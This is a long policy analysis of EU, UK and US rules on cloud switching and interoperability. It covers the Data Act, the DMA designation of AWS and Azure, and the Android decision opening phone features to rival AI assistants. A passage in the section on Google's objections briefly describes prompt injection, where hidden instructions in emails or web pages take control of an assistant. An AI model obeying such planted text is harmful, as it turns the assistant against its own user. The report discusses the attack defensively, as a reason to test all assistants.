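Tabata points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that these are established OAuth practices, so companies can use the identity systems and skills they already have. But the old registration method still works for now, and Zhou and Zhang took their measurements before the release. Nobody has yet shown that the changes made servers safer.

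The US standards institute NIST is working on the wider question of how to identify agents and limit what they may do. If an agent refunds 240 euros, for example, the shop should be able to tell which agent did it, for whom and with whose permission. In February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, a co-author of the concept paper, was due to present the next steps on 10 November. The draft proposes further work and doesn't require companies to do anything.

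## What interoperability rules now require of cloud providers

Companies use protocols such as MCP by choice, but EU law also gives cloud providers duties towards customers who want to leave. Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act has applied to any cloud provider with EU customers, wherever it is based. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes further duties on the largest technology companies, and on 8 December 2026 the European Commission extended it to AWS and Microsoft's Azure. The UK has so far relied on voluntary commitments, and the US on investigations.

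Both EU laws date from before most businesses used language models, so working out what they entitle the furniture shop to requires some interpretation.

### How long a provider can take to let a customer go

The Data Act requires a written contract that lets the customer switch to another provider or to its own machines. According to the original 2023 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the provider can require no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 calendar days to complete the move, and must help the customer and keep the service running in the meantime. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it.

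A provider that can't complete the move within 30 days must tell the customer within 14 working days of the request, explain the technical reasons and propose a new period of up to seven months. The provider has to prove that the delay is justified. The customer can also extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs.

| Step | Normal case | Longest delay the provider can impose |
|---|---|---|
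| The shop gives notice | 1 March | 1 March |
| The notice period ends | 1 May | 1 May |
| The move is complete | 31 May | 1 December |
| The provider may erase the data | 30 June | 31 December |

The shop can open a second account and send its requests to another model on 2 March. The time limits matter more to a company with a long contract or a lot of stored data, and they apply only when the customer wants to leave. The switching rules set no minimum notice for retiring a model, so Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice is its own policy.

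### Switching charges end in January 2027

A switching charge is a fee for the work the Act requires a provider to do when a customer leaves, including transferring data out of the provider's systems. Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge only what the switch costs them. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge for it at all.

Suppose the shop stores 2,000 gigabytes of product photos and chat records, and the old provider incurs 40 euros in costs to send them to a new one. The old provider may charge the shop those 40 euros until the deadline, after which it must bear the cost itself.

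The shop will still owe the ordinary fees until its contract ends, and a fixed-term contract can include a proportionate penalty for leaving early. The provider can also charge for extra help the shop orders.

Providers may still charge customers who use two providers at once for transfers between them, but only at cost. A hospital may therefore have to keep paying to copy its records to a backup provider every night, even though it would pay nothing to transfer them if it left completely. According to the Act's introductory text, leaving is a one-off transfer, whereas parallel use can continue indefinitely. That is a fair reason to let providers recover their costs, but the rule favours customers who leave over those who want protection against an outage.

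The January deadline will make little difference to a shop that only uses a model service, because its text costs almost nothing to transfer. The 10,000 pages in the earlier search-index example would fill roughly 20 megabytes. Most of the expense of switching comes from testing prompts and rewriting code, which the Act doesn't count as a switching charge because the shop does that work itself.

### Different duties for infrastructure and software

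The Act's technical duties depend on what the provider sells. A company that rents out raw infrastructure, such as servers and networks, must take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve *functional equivalence* at the new provider, meaning that the same input should produce a "materially comparable outcome" for features that both services offer. The old provider has to supply information, support and, where appropriate, tools, but it doesn't have to rebuild anything on a competitor's machines.

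Providers of software and development platforms have different duties. They must offer open interfaces, free of charge, to their customers and to the companies those customers are moving to, with enough information for others to write software that works with the interfaces. If the EU publishes a common standard for a type of service, providers must become compatible with it after a transition of at least 12 months. If no such standard exists, customers can ask for their data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format.

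Functional equivalence would be very demanding to apply to language models. Xu and Wu's tests showed that even successive OpenAI models can give sharply different answers to the same question, and a provider has no control over a competitor's model. The rule covers only infrastructure, so the shop can't require its old provider to help make Gemini answer like Claude.

### Which duties apply to a model service?

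The EU Data Act covers "data processing services", which give customers network access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources with little effort on either side. In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* (2026), Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that a model sold to businesses by the token fits this definition because the customer is in substance buying computing power. Gauci thinks the case is even stronger for Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, since the Act already covers the clouds they run on.

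Consumer chatbots probably fall outside the definition. The Commission's January 2026 guidance gives music streaming as an example of a service the Act doesn't cover, because subscribers pay for music and not for configurable computing. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is paying for an answer. Business versions are harder to classify, especially if customers can manage users, set retention periods and run their own fine-tuned models.

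Gauci doesn't say which of the two sets of technical duties applies to model services, but the text suggests that the software rules do. The infrastructure rules apply only to services "limited to infrastructural elements" that don't include access to the software running on them. A model service sells access to that software, and the customer can't install anything else on the machine.

| How a business gets its model | Does the Act apply? | Technical duties |
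|---|---|---|
| Rents a server and installs an open-weight model | Yes | Help with functional equivalence |
| Uses a hosted model through Bedrock or Azure | Almost certainly | Open interfaces and data export |
| Buys from the developer by the token | Probably | Open interfaces and data export |
| Uses a business chatbot with its own settings and models | Depends on the product | Open interfaces and data export, if covered |
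| Uses an ordinary consumer chatbot | Probably not | None |
| Orders an assistant built mainly for its own needs | Yes, if it meets the definition | Open interfaces and data export, but no duty to follow common standards |

The provider of a custom-built assistant may also continue to charge for switching after January 2027. This exemption doesn't cover products that the provider sells widely from its catalogue, such as a chatbot that differs between customers only in its logo.

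Another exemption covers test versions that a provider offers for a limited time. AI developers often release a new model as a "preview" that businesses can already pay to use. It isn't obvious that such a preview counts as a test version, and a provider could keep a popular model in preview for months. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide such cases.

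A small host that rents its machines from AWS is both a customer and a provider under the Act. It can use the switching rules to leave AWS, but it must give its own customers the same rights.

### Can the shop take its fine-tuned model?

A customer who switches can take its *exportable data*, which the Act defines as the input and output data that the customer's use of the service generated or helped to generate. This includes the shop's stored conversations and the examples it uploaded for fine-tuning. The definition excludes trade secrets of the provider or another company and anything protected by their intellectual property rights.

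The parameters of a fine-tuned model are a harder case because they come partly from the provider and partly from the shop's examples. One common method of fine-tuning keeps the two parts separate. It leaves each large table of numbers in the original model, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. These two small tables are called an *adapter*. The shop could argue that it helped generate the adapter because the training used its examples. The provider could reply that the adapter also depends on its secret model and training method.

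Winning this argument wouldn't help the shop much if the original model is secret. An adapter for Claude contains only adjustments to Claude's parameters, so it's useless without those parameters.

The shop has a better case if it fine-tuned an open-weight model such as Llama. The Act also lets customers take their *digital assets*, including applications, if they have a right to use them that doesn't depend on the contract with the old provider. The licence for an open-weight model can give the shop that right, and it could combine the adapter with another copy of the model at a new host. The shop would still need a contract that doesn't give the old host ownership of the adapter.

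| Item | Can the customer take it? |
|---|---|
| Stored conversations and training examples | Yes |
| Embeddings made from the shop's documents | Probably, but a different embedding model can't use them |
| Adapter for an open-weight model | Probably, if the licence and contract allow it |
| Adapter for a secret model | Doubtful, and of little use |
| The secret model itself | No |
| Security records whose export would expose weaknesses in the service | No |

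Gauci reads the Act more narrowly, writing that it gives no way to obtain training data, model weights or "model outputs as such". This is convincing for the provider's own training data and weights, but seems too broad for outputs, because the definition of exportable data expressly includes them. Gauci relies partly on a passage that excludes information derived by complex proprietary algorithms, but that passage concerns data from connected products such as cars, and the switching rules define exportable data separately.

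The Act doesn't mention fine-tuned models, so whether it covers them is a matter of interpretation. But every contract must list all the categories of data and digital assets that the customer can take. The shop should read that list before it pays for fine-tuning, while it can still choose another host.

### Proposed changes to the Data Act

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act in its Digital Omnibus package. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks them in the text of the law. The proposal would relax switching rules for some customised services and smaller providers with older contracts. According to Gauci, it would also give companies stronger grounds for refusing to share trade secrets.

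The EU was still negotiating the package in May 2026, when Gauci's article appeared. Switching charges still seem set to end on 12 January 2027, the date Robinson (2026) gave on 9 December in *EU names AWS and Azure the first DMA cloud gatekeepers*. A company negotiating a customised contract should check the latest version of the law, because the proposed exceptions could affect the contract.

### Why the Commission designated AWS and Azure

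The DMA normally identifies gatekeepers by size. A company must have an annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. Its service must also have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. AWS and Azure did not meet all these thresholds. Kirkwood, citing Bloomberg, explains that cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count.

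The Commission can still designate a company after an investigation if its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers and has a lasting position in the market. It opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 and confirmed its preliminary findings just over a year later. The Dutch competition authority helped through a joint team, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

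The European Commission gave several reasons for the decision. AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU and have led the market for almost 20 years. Businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail use them to reach consumers. Their size, range and proprietary features make customers dependent on them, and Amazon's and Microsoft's investments in AI strengthen this position.

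Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until 8 June 2027, to comply. After that, they could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. Amazon called the decision wrong on the facts and the law and plans to appeal, while Microsoft objected that Google was left out. An appeal to the EU courts doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders it, so Amazon still has to prepare for the June deadline.

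### Does the decision cover hosted models?

The Commission's announcement mentions AI only as something that strengthens AWS and Azure, and doesn't list the individual products the decision covers.

Bedrock is probably included because it is part of AWS, Amazon runs it on AWS infrastructure, and the DMA defines cloud computing much as the Data Act does. The same argument applies to models that Microsoft runs on Azure. Claude Platform on AWS is less certain because Anthropic runs the model. The full text of the decision, or a later dispute, may settle the question.

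The decision doesn't apply to services that Anthropic and OpenAI sell directly, or to Google Cloud. A business that buys Claude through Bedrock could therefore gain DMA rights that it wouldn't have if it bought the same model from Anthropic. The Data Act probably covers the business in both cases.

### What Articles 6(6) and 6(9) add

Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper from restricting its users' ability to switch between programs and services they reach through its platform. Bedrock offers Amazon's own Nova models alongside Claude, so if the article applies there, AWS couldn't make it technically harder for a customer to replace Nova with Claude. The article covers only switching within a gatekeeper's platform, so it wouldn't help the customer leave AWS.

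Article 6(9) is more useful to a customer who wants to leave a provider. It gives end users free and effective *data portability*, including continuous, real-time access to the data they provide or generate. A customer could use this access to keep an up-to-date copy at another provider instead of waiting for a single export at the end of its contract.

Both articles protect "end users", which may not include the furniture shop. Under the DMA, a company is a business user when it uses a gatekeeper's service to supply goods or services to others, and an end user when it uses the service for anything else. The shop's assistant serves shoppers, so the shop is probably a business user of AWS for that purpose. If it used AWS only for payroll, it would probably be an end user.

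Robinson points out that business users have similar rights under Article 6(10). But they can get personal data only if it relates directly to a person's use of their product and that person agrees. The shop might therefore need the shopper's consent before using this right to copy the message about order 5512.

Continuous access under these DMA articles is free, whereas the Data Act lets providers pass on their costs when a customer uses two clouds in parallel. A hospital that copies its records from AWS to a second provider every night could argue that the DMA entitles it to do so for free. AWS could reply that the DMA covers access to the data but does not rule out every transfer fee. The Commission will have to clarify this, because continuous access would be valuable for backups like these.

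It is also unclear which articles the Commission will enforce for cloud services. Kirkwood expects Articles 6(6) and 6(9) to apply directly. Robinson, citing Reuters, says a Commission official instead listed data access and portability, limits on the use of customers' data, and fair terms for ending a contract. That list covers the subject of Article 6(9) but may not cover that of Article 6(6).

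The official's other two points could matter for AI too. Article 6(2) stops a gatekeeper from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. If Bedrock is covered, AWS couldn't study Anthropic's sales there to decide how to price Nova. Article 6(13) bans disproportionate conditions for ending a contract, such as excessive exit penalties. That ban could limit the early termination penalties that the Data Act still allows.

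### The interoperability duty that leaves out cloud

The DMA's interoperability duties apply only to certain types of service. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same features its own products can use. It covers operating systems and virtual assistants, and it is the basis of the Commission's decision on Android. Article 7 requires large messaging services to let users exchange messages with people on other services. AWS and Azure are gatekeepers for cloud computing, so neither article applies to them.

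On the day of the decision, Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, referred to "a DMA provision on interoperability that does not apply to cloud" in a speech reported in Reuters' *AI and cloud services are priority, with more investigations coming* (2026). The Commission is examining whether extending the provision to cloud would make it easier for customers to use several clouds at once.

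This is part of the third investigation that the Commission opened in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), the first two concerned AWS and Azure, while the third examines whether the DMA works for cloud computing. The Commission must by law report within 18 months, so the result is due around May 2027, shortly before AWS and Azure have to comply with the existing duties.

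Under the DMA, the Commission can extend an existing duty from one type of service to another without a new law. It does this through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A new type of duty would require ordinary legislation, which usually takes much longer.

Suppose the shop keeps its order records on AWS, and Bedrock can read them through a fast internal connection that outside models can't use. The current portability rules would let the shop copy the records elsewhere. An interoperability duty modelled on Article 6(7) might require AWS to let a competing model service use the same connection. That would help customers combine services from different companies, but AWS's objection that opening internal interfaces delays security updates would also apply.

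### The UK relies on voluntary commitments

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reached similar conclusions about the market but has taken a different approach. Its final report in July 2025 confirmed its earlier findings on technical barriers and data-transfer fees. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms make it harder for other cloud providers to compete for customers who use Microsoft software.

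The CMA has only partly followed its own recommendation to investigate both AWS and Microsoft. On 31 March 2026, it accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services instead and promised to review progress after six months. In May, it opened an inquiry into Microsoft's business software, which includes products that many companies can't easily replace. If the CMA designates Microsoft as having "strategic market status", it could impose binding rules on the company and fine it for breaking them.

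The Computer Weekly opinion article *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* argues that the CMA needs enforceable commitments because large technology companies often find ways around regulators' demands. The concern is reasonable, since a customer can't go to court over a promise that Microsoft made only to a regulator. The six-month review puts some pressure on the companies only if the CMA is prepared to impose rules when they fall short.

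The voluntary approach has one advantage over the EU's, which is that Microsoft's promised process for requesting new connections to Azure deals directly with interoperability, while the DMA's binding duties for Azure don't yet. If Microsoft grants most reasonable requests, UK customers could get better connections between clouds before EU customers have a legal right to them.

### What is known about the US inquiry

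The US has no equivalent of the Data Act or the DMA. Its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces general competition law, usually by investigating a company and then suing it or negotiating a settlement.

The FTC's public work on cloud computing includes a 2023 request for comments on the industry and a January 2025 staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It warned that such deals could make changing cloud providers more expensive for the developers.

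Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation into Microsoft, covering its cloud services, software licensing, security products and AI. Later reports said that the agency had demanded information from Microsoft's competitors. The FTC doesn't normally discuss open investigations, so these accounts rely on unnamed sources and may be incomplete. An investigation alone doesn't require Microsoft to change its services.

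### Which measures require security?

The Data Act has the clearest security requirement of these measures. The provider must maintain a high level of security throughout a switch, including while the data is in transit and while the customer can still retrieve it. According to the Act's introductory text, the provider should extend the level of security it promised for the service to the parts of the switch it controls. The same duty applies when a customer uses two services in parallel.

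| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | In force | High security during switching and parallel use; common standards must not harm security |
| DMA duties for AWS and Azure | Binding from June 2027 | None in Articles 6(6) and 6(9), but other EU security and privacy laws still apply |
| UK commitments | Voluntary | No binding requirement |
| UK inquiry into Microsoft's business software | Opened in May 2026 | None |
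| US inquiry into Microsoft | Known mainly from press reports | None |

Under the Data Act, customers and competitors can't demand that a provider compromise the security and integrity of its service to meet the technical duties on switching. This limit protects customers who stay, but it also gives the provider a possible reason to refuse a request.

The Act also requires providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. Providers must publish a general description of their measures and say which country's law applies to their infrastructure. The shop can use this information to compare hosts before signing a contract.

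None of the EU duties requires a provider to prove which model answered a request. The old host could transfer all the shop's conversations securely and on time, and the new host could still serve a quantised model under the full model's name.

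## When may security justify refusing access?

Under the Data Act, a provider can refuse a request that would compromise its service's security. A customer who is refused needs a way to tell a real danger from an excuse. The European Commission faced this problem when it decided, on 16 July 2026, how Google must open Android phones to AI assistants that compete with its own, Gemini. Google objected that this would put users at risk. The legal duty behind the decision doesn't cover cloud services, but providers of model services could raise many of the same objections.

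### The duty and its exception

The decision applies Article 6(7) of the DMA, which gives other companies free and effective access to the features a gatekeeper's own services use. If Gemini opens when someone holds down the home button, competing assistants must be able to do the same.

The article also has an exception that lets the gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop this access from compromising the integrity of its system, as long as it justifies them. A measure is strictly necessary only if nothing milder would protect the system equally well, and proportionate only if it doesn't restrict competitors more than the danger warrants. Suppose Google denied competing assistants all access to the microphone because it feared they would record people secretly. If a permission request and a visible recording signal would protect users just as well, the ban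 would not be strictly necessary.

Integrity is narrower than security. An assistant that damages Android's lock screen harms the system's integrity. One that sells messages it had permission to read may break privacy law, but it leaves Android working as designed. In a March 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, the Commission concluded that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but chose integrity alone, according to *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary.

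### What competing assistants gain

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. They can install ChatGPT or Claude as ordinary apps, but Android reserves many deeper functions almost exclusively for Gemini. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open.

| Feature | What a competing assistant could do | Can Google require certification? |
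|---|---|---|
| Home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Wake words | Respond to its own spoken name, even with the screen off | No |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| App data stored on the phone | Search several apps' data in one place | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Show a flight number when someone asks about it | Yes |
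| Structured integration | Send a message or schedule a meeting through another app | Yes |
| Screen automation | Order food by operating a delivery app in the background | Yes |
| System integration | Turn off Bluetooth or dim the screen | Yes |
| Models built into Android | Use Google's small Gemini Nano models | No |
| Its own models on the phone | Process requests without sending them to the cloud | No |
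| Background execution | Finish a task while the user does something else | No |

Google has until 1 August 2027 to open these features, including on phones from other manufacturers. It has a year longer to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

### How the April draft changed

The draft measures that the Commission published for comment on 27 April listed 13 features. The final list is shorter mainly because the Commission combined some of them. For example, proactive suggestions now come under context-aware intelligence. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features in the final decision instead of 11.

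The economist Scott Morton (2026) describes the draft in detail in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The final decision gave Google more time and more control than the draft did.

| Subject | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | 1 January 2027 for many features | 1 August 2027 |
| Checks on competitors | Google may set eligibility criteria | Google may require certification for five "restricted features" |
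| Progress reports | Google supplies public versions of all five types | Google supplies a public version of the final report on each feature, and of the others only on request |
| Wake words | Google must create or open a programming interface | Google must provide the function but can choose how |

The certification system is the most important change. Google must publish its final criteria by 1 May 2027 and start accepting applications that day. Each assessment can take no more than four weeks. Google can require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that acts on a user's behalf. It can also require the developer to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses, but it can't add commercial conditions.

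Independent organisations can also certify assistants, but Google approves those organisations, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users.

### Google's objections

Google replied to the decision in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, warning of "undermining vital privacy and security guardrails". Google said that assistants already have safe access to Android's capabilities because phone makers help vet them, and that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting.

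In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, published in August, Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) object to letting apps receive ambient data without certification, which they describe as "giving any unvetted app continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens". The Commission says that competitors will get this data under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. A competing assistant therefore couldn't listen more secretly than Google's own services do, but a dishonest developer could still misuse the recordings once a user had agreed. Google has a point, since it is hard to see why an assistant should need a certificate to dim the screen but not to receive a continuous microphone feed.

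Kleidermacher and Liderman also object that users must be able to bypass certification and give any app high-risk powers such as screen automation. They call such loopholes "a gift to scammers", who could talk a frightened person through the steps over the phone. The Commission defends consent as a way for users to choose which assistants can reach which features. Consent works well when users are comparing two assistants, but much less well when a scammer has convinced them that their bank is calling.

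Their evidence of harm is mixed. They cite an estimate that scams cost people $442 billion in one year, which shows that fraud is a serious problem but not how much competing assistants would add to it. *Prompt injection* is a more relevant danger. In this attack, hidden instructions in an email or web page take control of an assistant that reads them. But Gemini also reads emails and web pages, so this is a reason to test every assistant, including Google's.

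Twelve security specialists signed the article to support its call for more consultation with experts. Several work for companies that test or certify products and could gain business from a certification system. Apple (2026) also told the Commission that the draft would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", such as accidental recordings. Apple has a stake in the outcome because Article 6(7) also applies to iPhones.

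Another objection is that the decision conflicts with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to design secure products. DEKRA, a testing company that Kleidermacher and Liderman quote, says the Act is meant to minimise a device's exposure, while the DMA opens powerful functions to outsiders. The Commission replies that EU security and privacy laws still apply. They do, but Google has to work out how to comply with both the Act and the decision.

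### The case for opening Android

Scott Morton argues that competing assistants need deep access to phones because most people carry only one. An assistant that can't see the screen or act in other apps is less useful, however good its model is. It therefore attracts fewer users, and its developer has less experience to learn from.

Scott Morton compares this with internet search, where Google paid Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches made through the default setting on Apple's devices. In 2024, a US court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through such deals. By then, its competitors had spent years without the users they needed to improve. Scott Morton therefore wants regulators to act before one company dominates AI assistants.

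It is uncertain whether that would happen without the decision. Scott Morton accepts that competition between AI companies is currently strong, and Google says that tens of millions of people use competing AI apps on Android every day. But those apps mostly answer questions, whereas the dispute is about assistants that carry out tasks across the phone.

In a passage about Apple, Scott Morton also rejects the privacy argument, because users are asking for an assistant that reads their emails and checks their bank balance, and because the operating system's owner can set standards for the companies that supply it. The first reason is weaker than Scott Morton suggests, because someone who wants an assistant to read their email hasn't agreed to poor security. The second is convincing, because standards can exclude careless companies without excluding every competitor.

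### Does certification give Google too much control?

Wolters Kluwer's criticism of the decision is the opposite of Google's. The five restricted features are among the most valuable to a competing assistant, and Google can now help decide who gets them. Criteria such as being "adequately hardened" are also hard to measure. A regulator can test whether a programming interface works, but has to rely on somebody's judgement about whether an assistant is hardened enough.

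The commentary contrasts this with the 2025 decision on Apple, in which the Commission said that access "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper" and that a gatekeeper can't reject companies merely because it doesn't trust them. The Commission had earlier read the exception as covering only integrity, but it now lets Google set conditions on privacy and security as well.

The change may reflect a difference in risk, since an assistant that can open a banking app can do much more damage than faulty headphones. The greater risk justifies stricter checks, but it doesn't justify Google's control over both the certifiers and the appeals.

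Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that outside certifiers could approve apps "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". This seems overstated if, as Wolters Kluwer reports, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates. Google wants the final say on each app because it sees attacks across many phones. A regulator could use that knowledge by requiring certifiers to consider Google's evidence, while leaving the decision to someone who doesn't sell a competing assistant.

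### Google's appeal

On 29 September, Google announced that it had appealed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, a senior director at the company, as saying the EU's decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android". The case is before the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. As in Amazon's case, the deadline still applies unless the court suspends the decision.

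Two earlier EU rulings do not settle how much control over certification a gatekeeper may keep. In a dispute about Android Auto, which connects phones to car displays, Google cited security concerns and the lack of a suitable app template. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that dominant companies must allow interoperability unless there are valid security risks, and should develop missing templates within a reasonable time, according to Digital Watch's *Google loses European court battle over Android Auto access*. That case arose under general competition law. Apple challenged the legality of the DMA's interoperability provision, but the General Court ruled the challenge inadmissible, as the Court of Justice of the European Union reported.

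### Four questions for a cloud provider

The Android dispute suggests four questions to ask when a cloud provider refuses access on security grounds:

1. What specific harm has the provider shown?
2. Would a narrower safeguard prevent it?
3. Do the provider's own products meet the same test?
4. Who decides, and who hears an appeal?

These questions are a way to judge a refusal, not a statement of the law. They also don't require a provider to publish details that would help attackers. For example, AWS's evidence about internal interfaces could convince a regulator without being made public.

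### A monitoring tool that wants the shop's logs

Suppose the furniture shop's provider also sells a monitoring dashboard. The shop prefers a competitor's tool, which checks for mistaken refunds and sudden spending that might come from a stolen key. The tool needs continuous access to the shop's *model logs*, the records of its prompts, answers, tool calls and costs. The provider refuses, saying such access would be insecure.

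Some of the risks are real. The logs contain shoppers' names, addresses and complaints, so a thief who broke into the monitoring company could steal them. The company could also collect model answers from many customers and use them for distillation. If the provider gave it the shop's main access key, the company could send requests at the shop's expense. But a general statement that cybercrime is rising would not show that this tool causes any of these harms.

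Safeguards short of refusing access could address most of these concerns. The provider could issue a separate key that can only read the shop's logs and expires after a month. The shop could replace names and addresses before sharing anything, and a contract could forbid the company from training models on the answers.

Limiting what the company receives also reduces the damage from a theft. If the assistant has 1,000 conversations a day and the company keeps them all for 30 days, a thief could steal 30,000. If the company receives only the 30 conversations a day that involve refunds and keeps them for a week, the thief could steal 210. The tool could still check every refund, and it could detect unusual spending from daily totals alone.

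| What the tool asks for | Main danger | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and numbers of requests | Reveals how busy the shop is | Allow, if the shop agrees |
| Prompts, answers and tool calls | Exposes shoppers' data | Allow a limited, read-only feed with personal details removed |
| Detailed scores from the safety filters | Helps attackers learn what the filters miss | Refuse, but show whether a filter blocked the request |
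| Power to stop a refund | A fault or break-in could disrupt the service | Require a separate permission and an independent security test |
| Logs that include other customers' data | Breaks other customers' confidentiality | Refuse |

The provider's own dashboard should face the same test. If the dashboard shows conversations within seconds, the provider needs a good reason to give the competitor only a weekly file. The provider could fairly object that it already holds the logs, while the competitor's tool creates a second place to steal them from. That justifies requiring good security from the competitor, and the shop can weigh the remaining risk. But if the provider requires an outside security audit of the competitor's tool, its own dashboard should pass one too.

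The shop should decide who may read its own logs, but data protection law should limit that choice because shoppers never chose the monitoring company. The provider should decide how to protect its internal systems and other customers. If the shop and the provider disagree about whether the tool is safe, an independent tester should assess it against published criteria, perhaps within the four weeks that the Commission allows for Android assistants. The provider could still cut off the tool immediately during an attack, but it should have to give its reasons to an appeals body that it didn't appoint.

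A refusal could even make the shop less secure. If the shop can't get its logs from the provider, it might send its traffic through an outside router that records everything. The router's operator could change the shop's messages on the way, which the monitoring tool couldn't have done because it would have received only copies.
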